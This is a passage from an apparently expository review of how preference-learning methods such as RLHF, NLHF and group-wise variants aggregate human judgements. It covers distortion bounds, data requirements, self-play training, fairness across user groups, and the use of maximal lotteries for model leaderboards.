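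Conversely, a method can fit rewards and still follow majorities. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the individual answers on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. This turns the fit into a version of the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head wins. In the exponential example, with enough people judging each pair, majority labels would put a above b, because a beats b and both lose to c. The worst-case results for RLHF apply to fits on individual answers.

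### The reply

Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF could do when the compared responses have the same distribution as the reference policy's responses. Their exponential example depends on a large difference between the two. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICML 2026) takes up this question. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

They reply that the mismatch causes the exponential loss, not RLHF itself. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips the fitted rewards to a fixed range before training the policy. In what they call a representative regime of KL regularisation, its distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the log density ratio between μ and the reference policy. For instance, if the two probabilities of a response never differ by more than a factor of 1,000, B is 6.9. Without any mismatch, the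 distortion is O(β), the same order as for NLHF.

The exponential example shows why matching the distributions helps. If the comparisons came from the reference policy, nearly all of them would be between a and b, and a would get the higher reward. If instead the reference policy produced c as often as it appears in the comparisons, RLHF could output c, which almost everyone likes best.

Clipping can help even when the mismatch remains. Suppose developers raise every reward below −5 to −5. Then a and b have the same reward, RLHF keeps them equally likely, and the loss at β = 10 drops from a factor of 220 to a factor of 2.

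The bound also implies that the mismatch must be extreme. The loss grows with the logarithm of the density ratio, so it can be exponential in β only if that logarithm grows almost exponentially in β. Gölz and colleagues do make ε shrink that fast in their proof. With ordinary RLHF at β = 10 and c in virtually all comparisons, an ε of 10⁻²⁰ keeps the loss below a factor of 6 at every budget. The fitted rewards favour b over a by only 0.35 but c over b by 7.6, so a budget that lets RLHF move nearly all the probability from a to b also lets it raise c. The loss can exceed 180 only when ε is around 10⁻⁷². A single long text can easily be that improbable, but ε is the total probability of every response like c. The versions with smaller minorities need an even smaller ε, because their fitted rewards for a and b are nearly equal.

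The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss from a mismatch as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme" and presents the findings as theoretical support for using RLHF. The findings are a good answer to the exponential result for developers who can ask people to compare responses sampled from the model they are about to train. They are a weaker answer for developers who reuse comparisons of other models' responses, because the βB result is tight up to logarithmic factors, so some populations do lose more as the mismatch grows.

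NLHF keeps two advantages, the first of which is a smaller constant factor in its distortion. Brodkey and colleagues point out that the O(β) result matches the order of NLHF's distortion but not its exact value. Ordinary RLHF has a larger constant even without a mismatch. In the earlier population, it still picks c when the reference policy also chooses b 99% of the time, provided the budget allows every policy. RLHF's distortion is therefore at least about β for large β, compared with β/2 for NLHF. Clipping is unlikely to help in that example because the three fitted rewards differ by less than 0.001.

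NLHF's other advantage is that its bound does not depend on how developers choose the pairs. The O(β) result requires them to draw both responses in each pair independently from the reference policy, which rules out the ladder. However, NLHF's bound assumes unlimited comparisons, and approaching that limit takes many comparisons when some pairs are rare. If the exponential example at β = 10 contains 3,100 near-copies of c, only one comparison in 4.8 million is between a and b, and NLHF needs enough of those to establish that a wins.

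## What must hold before the guarantee applies in practice

The NLHF theorem concerns one prompt, a finite list of responses and a policy that can give those responses any probabilities within the KL budget. It also assumes training solves the game exactly. A real language model meets none of these conditions. The theorem also makes assumptions about the users.

### From limited data to a language model

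With n users who each compare d pairs of responses, Gölz and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{AvgUtil}_n(\mathrm{NLHF})\ge\frac{U^*}{D(\beta)}-O\!\left(\frac1\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log(mn)}{n\cdot\min\{1,\,d\mu_{\min}^2\}}}+\frac{\log(mn)}{n\beta\mu_{\min}^2}\right),$$

where μ_min is the probability of the rarest response in the distribution that supplies the comparisons. The square appears because two rare responses meet only if both draws are rare. With 100 equally likely responses, 1/μ_min² is 10,000, and any given pair makes up one comparison in 5,000. Estimating that pair's win rate with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 100 answers, and so about half a million comparisons in total.

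The O(·) omits a constant, but Brodkey and colleagues prove a bound with explicit constants for an algorithm that approximates the NLHF policy. For 100 responses, β = log 99 and no KL limit, their bound requires about 260 million comparisons of randomly chosen pairs to keep the extra loss in average utility within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The requirement falls to about 5 million if one response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other is chosen at random from the rest. Worst-case bounds usually overstate how many comparisons are needed, but both figures are for a single prompt.

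For open-ended text, nobody can compare more than a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. Developers therefore train a preference model, a network that reads a prompt and two responses and predicts the win rate. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model trained on such sparse data must generalise to new responses, new prompts and people who supplied no comparisons. The theorem does not cover this step, though its proof does show how much a given error would cost. If every predicted win rate is within e of the true one, the NLHF policy wins at least 1/2 − e of its comparisons with the best permitted policy, and the last step of the proof gives

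$$\mathrm{AvgUtil}(\pi_{\mathrm{NLHF}})\ge\frac{U^*}{D(\beta)}-\frac{4e}{\beta}.$$

At β = log 99, preference-model errors of up to five percentage points cause a loss of at most 0.044. Stopping training early can cause the same loss if the resulting policy wins only 45% of its comparisons with the best permitted policy. This is hard to check, because a policy with a good win rate against a few existing models may still lose badly to some other policy. The preference model's errors may also be largest where they matter most, since training favours responses that the model overrates.

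A model that generalises across responses can fail to reproduce even a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this by Luise Ge and colleagues for rewards that are linear in fixed features of the responses. Every annotator may prefer x to y, yet the fitted reward may rank y higher because the same few weights must also fit all the other comparisons. The proof concerns reward models, but a preference model also shares its weights across comparisons, so it could fail in the same way.

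The restriction to one prompt matters less. The linearisation lemma holds for each prompt, and therefore on average over prompts, and the rest of the proof works if the permitted policies form a convex set. The policies that a single network can represent generally do not form one, because a mixture of two networks' outputs may be impossible for any network of that size to reproduce. Developers could get around this by storing several versions of the model and picking one at random for each query.

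### Solving the game by self-play

The simplest form of self-play trains each version of a model to beat the previous one, which can make the versions cycle. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the best reply to A is C, to C is B, and to B is A. Averaged over time, this gives the three responses equal probability, whereas the maximal lottery gives them 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by taking small steps and pulling the policy back towards the reference (MD stands for mirror descent, a standard optimisation method). In each round it forms an opponent between the current policy and the reference policy, then raises the probability of responses that beat this opponent:

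$$\bar\pi_t(x)\propto\pi_t(x)^{1-\eta\lambda}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{\eta\lambda},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(x)\propto\bar\pi_t(x)\,e^{\eta M(x,\bar\pi_t)}.$$

Here η is the step size, λ is the weight of the KL penalty, and M(x, π̄_t) is the expected margin of x over the opponent. The policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

A language model cannot carry out this update for every possible text. Instead, the model and its opponent each write a response, the preference model predicts which one users would prefer, and the prediction serves as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement-learning step. This takes more computation than RLHF because it also requires generating and judging the opponent's responses. A reward model can score eight responses in eight evaluations, but comparing every pair takes 28 evaluations.

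*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) reviews work showing that self-play with standard online-learning algorithms finds the equilibrium of the two-player game. For several newer algorithms the latest policy converges, so developers need not average over all the earlier ones. Cai and Zheng also cite strong results with large language models. But the bound D(β) may not apply to a method that has been changed to get better results. For example, they note that Wu and colleagues (2025) got better results than NLHF by training against several different opponents, but that this no longer solves the original game.

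Experiments with these methods usually report win rates, which can be a poor guide to average utility and can favour one method by construction. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100,000 comparisons from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Against random recommendations, RLHF won 77.8% of the time and NLHF 77.1%. This test favours RLHF because RLHF picks the Borda winner, which is by definition the film with the highest average win rate against the others. The researchers also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model, but they compared their own method with DPO, not NLHF.

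Brodkey and colleagues measured average utility using people's ratings of four coffees and synthetic ratings of six written answers, but they did not train a language model.

### What the model assumes about users

The guarantee depends on β, which developers do not know, and it weakens as β grows. The model also assumes that every user has the same β. If β instead varies between 1 and 10, the few enthusiasts in the coin-flip population behind the lower bound could have β = 1 and everyone else β = 10, with the size of the minority adjusted so that every comparison is still a tie. The best response can then be almost 10.8 times as good as the others, compared with 5 times if everyone had β = 10. Applying the lemma with the smallest and largest β shows that NLHF's distortion is at most 10.8 in this range.

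Careless answers look like weak preferences. Someone who picks x over y 60% of the time may care little about the difference, or may care a lot but read too quickly. In the model, that rate always means they care little.

Averaging utilities also requires a common scale, on which 1 means the same for everyone. The ratio also depends on where zero is set. If two responses have average utilities of 0.1 and 0.2, choosing the worse one gives a ratio of 2. Adding 0.5 to every utility leaves the comparisons unchanged but lowers the ratio to 1.17.

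Users may not answer honestly either. Kim and colleagues used the film data to test how much a group with a shared favourite could gain by misreporting its preferences. The favourite's probability rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under NLHF, so NLHF was harder to manipulate.

### Groups within the population

A high average can hide poor results for some groups. Brodkey and colleagues address this with Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which can give different users different lotteries. It is meant for services that know something about their users, for example from account settings or saved preferences.

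Developers first specify the groups, which may overlap. GLHF keeps one lottery for each group and serves each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for all their groups. After the user compares two responses, GLHF updates those lotteries and gives more weight to the ones that did well against the mixture. The final policy averages over all rounds of training. One comparison per user is enough. The number of users required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups need more data.

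With enough comparisons, every group's distortion is at most D(β), measured against the best single lottery for that group. If the members of a group share a favourite response and the KL budget allows the policy to always give it, the bound falls to 1.

In the coffee study, 3,369 people rated four coffees from 1 to 5, and the ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1, served as utilities. Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison, preferring the coffee they had rated higher, with ties broken at random. The policies could have a KL divergence of at most 0.5 from the uniform lottery. The six groups were all respondents, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little or moderate coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home.

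For the second study, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, played 16 personas to rate six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", four of them correct and two wrong. Brodkey and colleagues combined the ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents.

Both studies measured utility on respondents whom they had left out of training. The table gives the distortion of the worst-served group, averaged over many runs:

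| Policy | Coffee ratings | Synthetic ratings |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Uniform lottery, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| GLHF with all six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

For coffee drinkers as a whole, NLHF had a distortion of 1.005, within about half a per cent of the best single lottery. It improved on the uniform lottery for the population but made several groups worse off, so its worst-group distortion is higher than with no training. Allowing NLHF to move further from the uniform lottery helped the population but hurt women, people aged 45 or over and those with less expertise. In the synthetic study, the uniform lottery did badly partly because it gave the two wrong answers a third of the time.

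The coffee result is encouraging for NLHF as a way to raise average utility, but the test was easy, since even the uniform lottery was only about 11% short of the benchmark for its worst-served group. The theory also gives no bound for this test, because respondents who always pick the higher-rated coffee correspond to an infinite β. With β = 4, the worst-group distortions were similar: 1.27 for NLHF and 1.09 for GLHF with the coffee ratings, and 1.32 and 1.06 with the synthetic ratings.

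The gap between the methods may be smaller for other groups. Brodkey and colleagues chose some groups because their preferences differed from the population's, and they had explored the coffee data beforehand. They also did not compare GLHF with other methods that use group membership.

### Proportionality and several responses

Kim and colleagues object to NLHF even when nobody knows which users belong to which group. If 51% of users prefer x to y, NLHF without a KL limit always gives x, but if 2% of users switch to preferring y, it always gives y. They propose that each response's probability should be at least a fixed fraction of the share of users who rank it first. Maximal lotteries, like Borda, fail this condition however small the fraction, because they can give zero probability to a response that some users rank first.

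Random dictator would match the first-choice shares exactly, but those shares cannot be calculated from win rates. However, the share of users who rank a response first cannot exceed its lowest win rate against any other response, and Kim and colleagues' method sets the probabilities in proportion to these upper limits. In the cycle of A, B and C, the lowest win rates are 45%, 40% and 30%, so the probabilities are 39%, 35% and 26%. These are very close to the first-choice shares in the earlier example's population, which are 40%, 35% and 25% if the indifferent users split evenly.

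Proportionality can reduce average utility. Suppose 80% of users value only x, the rest value only y, and everyone values their favourite at 1. Always giving x yields an average of 0.8, while giving x 80% of the time yields 0.68. With a 51–49 split, the averages are 0.51 and 0.50, so proportionality lowers the average least in a near tie, which is also where NLHF looks most arbitrary. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can meet their condition and also always choose a response that beats every other head to head. They offer a version with a parameter that adjusts the balance between the two goals.

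A service could instead show several responses and let the user choose. Cai and Zheng show that drawing them from the NLHF policy may not help. If 51% of users prefer x to y, four draws from the policy all produce x, and the other 49% do not get the response they want. Four draws from an even mixture of x and y would include both responses 88% of the time.

Cai and Zheng prove that for any number of draws k, there is a policy with the following guarantee against a single response from any rival. With probability at least k/(k + 1), a random user likes at least one of the policy's k responses as much as the rival's. For four draws this is 80%, and no method can guarantee more in general. NLHF can guarantee barely more than 50%, however many responses it draws. The better policy comes from a game with k + 1 players, in which each player tries to beat the combined responses of all the others.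 This game is harder to solve, and they know of no general proof that self-play converges when k is greater than 1. The policy is also a poor substitute for NLHF when users see only one response, because a policy designed for four draws then guarantees a win rate of only 20%, compared with 50% for NLHF.

### Model leaderboards

Many of the practical obstacles disappear when the options are whole AI models. A leaderboard compares a limited number of models, so each pair can collect many votes and a linear program can find the maximal lottery. There is also no policy to train. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard fits a Bradley–Terry score to each model, just as RLHF fits rewards to responses.

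Gölz and colleagues therefore warn that the top-ranked model may not serve users best on average. When votes are very reliable, another model could be better by a factor of about β. The leaderboard also shows new and highly ranked models more often, so it does not choose the two models in each pair independently, and without independence the loss has no upper limit. These are worst cases, and the paper leaves open whether they occur in the real rankings and whether maximal lotteries would do better.

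Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, applied maximal lotteries to leaderboard data and found that a small change in the mix of users can greatly change the result. In their example with three models, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to both of the others, while Spanish-speaking users prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Every win is by 80% to 20%. The maximal lottery is model 1 alone if 51% of users speak English, but splits almost evenly between models 1 and 3 if 49% do.

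This jump is nearly harmless for the population as a whole, because models 1 and 3 are almost tied when it happens. But Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1 by 80% to 20%, so which lottery the leaderboard reports matters a great deal to them.

Khalaf and colleagues found similar disagreements in real votes from LMArena, which they grouped by the language of the prompt. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly chosen language groups favoured different models 42% to 47% of the time. The maximal lottery computed from all the votes put all its probability on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse in some languages than in others.

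They propose *robust lotteries*, which maximise the lowest win rate over a range of possible user mixes. With the widest range, the robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, robust lotteries raised the win rate for the worst-served language group and lowered it modestly for the best-served groups. The drop in win rate from the original votes to the held-back votes also shrank, from about 6 percentage points to 2.

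Robust lotteries give up part of the guarantee for average utility, because they can lose to another lottery when all users are counted, and the bound D(β) requires at least a tie. If the robust lottery wins 45% of its comparisons with the best model, the guaranteed average utility falls by 0.044 at β = log 99.
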